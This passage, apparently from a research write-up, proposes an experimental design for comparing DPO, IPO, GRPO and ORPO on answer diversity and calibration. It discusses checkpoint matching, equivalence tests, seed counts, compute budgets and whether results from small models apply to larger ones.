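All five conditions would use the same prompts, SFT model and reward model. The starting model would write the fixed answers, and the reward model would rank these and the fresh answers. Comparing DPO on fixed and fresh answers would isolate the effect of using fresh answers, and comparing DPO with IPO on the same fixed answers would isolate the effect of the loss. Comparing GRPO with DPO on fresh answers would show whether scoring whole groups of answers adds anything to using fresh pairs. Every model should also use the same chat template and sampling settings, because Yun and colleagues found that the template alone can make a model's answers less diverse.

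The experimenters would save checkpoints throughout each run. Comparing them at equal KL divergence could show which condition gains the most quality for a given amount of change. They could also compare checkpoints at equal win rate to see whether models with indistinguishable benchmark scores behave differently. They should match checkpoints on one set of prompts and measure them on another, because when a checkpoint is picked for its score, that score is often partly luck.

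For each matched model, they would then collect:

- 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, to measure per-input diversity, and one answer to each prompt for cross-input diversity
- scores on at least two domains that the training data did not cover, together with the SFT model's scores on them
- confidence on questions with known answers, to measure calibration

Each run should also be repeated with several seeds. Skobelev and colleagues trained 100 small models on artificial languages at each of 100 dataset sizes to measure how much results vary between runs.

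To conclude that two algorithms are equal, experimenters need an equivalence test, because an ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference when there are too few runs. They first choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The algorithms count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within that margin.

In Li's experiment, ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points, a difference that was not significant after correction. If ORPO's scores varied as much between seeds as DPO's, the 90% interval for that lead would run from 1.4 to 6.8 points, so the two methods would also fail an equivalence test with a four-point margin.

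The number of seeds depends on the margin and on how much scores vary. If each method has $n$ runs and the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of the difference is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If two methods are truly equal, an equivalence test needs a margin of about three standard errors to have an 80% chance of passing. The standard deviation in Li's DPO runs was 2.3 points. At that level of variation, a four-point margin requires seven seeds per condition, and a two-point margin requires 24.

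Three base models and five conditions make 15 combinations. Trying three values of beta for each would take 45 runs, and repeating each combination seven times at its chosen value would take another 105. The total would be 150 runs, or 405 for a two-point margin. A team with less computing power could use two base models and leave out IPO, which would reduce the total to 60 at the wider margin. The studies by Li and by Spangher and colleagues were both larger, so 150 runs is realistic for small models. With 8B models it would be expensive, since Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 high-end GPUs for each main run.

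These numbers are only a starting point. Li's standard deviation comes from mathematics scores, and diversity and calibration would need their own margins and pilot runs. The calculation also treats the test prompts as fixed. A claim about chat in general would need several thousand prompts, because extra seeds don't reduce the error from having only 805. Three base models are too few to show that an effect is universal, although they would be enough to show that it differs in direction between them.

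### How far the results apply to larger systems

Most experiments on these causes used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and many used 7B or 8B models. Some conclusions don't depend on model size, because a win rate based on single answers doesn't measure variety, and two checkpoints can reach the same win rate at different distances from the reference policy. The advantage of fresh answers also persisted when Tang and colleagues used larger models, though even these were small by current standards.

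The size of each effect and the ranking of the algorithms are much less likely to carry over. Larger models start with different abilities, and their developers rarely rely on one algorithm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* that models now go through several training stages in sequence rather than just one. The effect of a stage can depend on the stages before it, as with Olmo 3, where DPO removed 4% of the base model's diversity in one version and 23% in another. Adding up the effects of separate small experiments would therefore be a poor way to predict how varied a current frontier model's answers are.

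Outsiders can measure how varied a finished system's answers are, but they need checkpoints from each training stage and details of the data to trace a loss of variety to one algorithm. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe the training pipelines of even widely used open-weight model families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3, as largely opaque.
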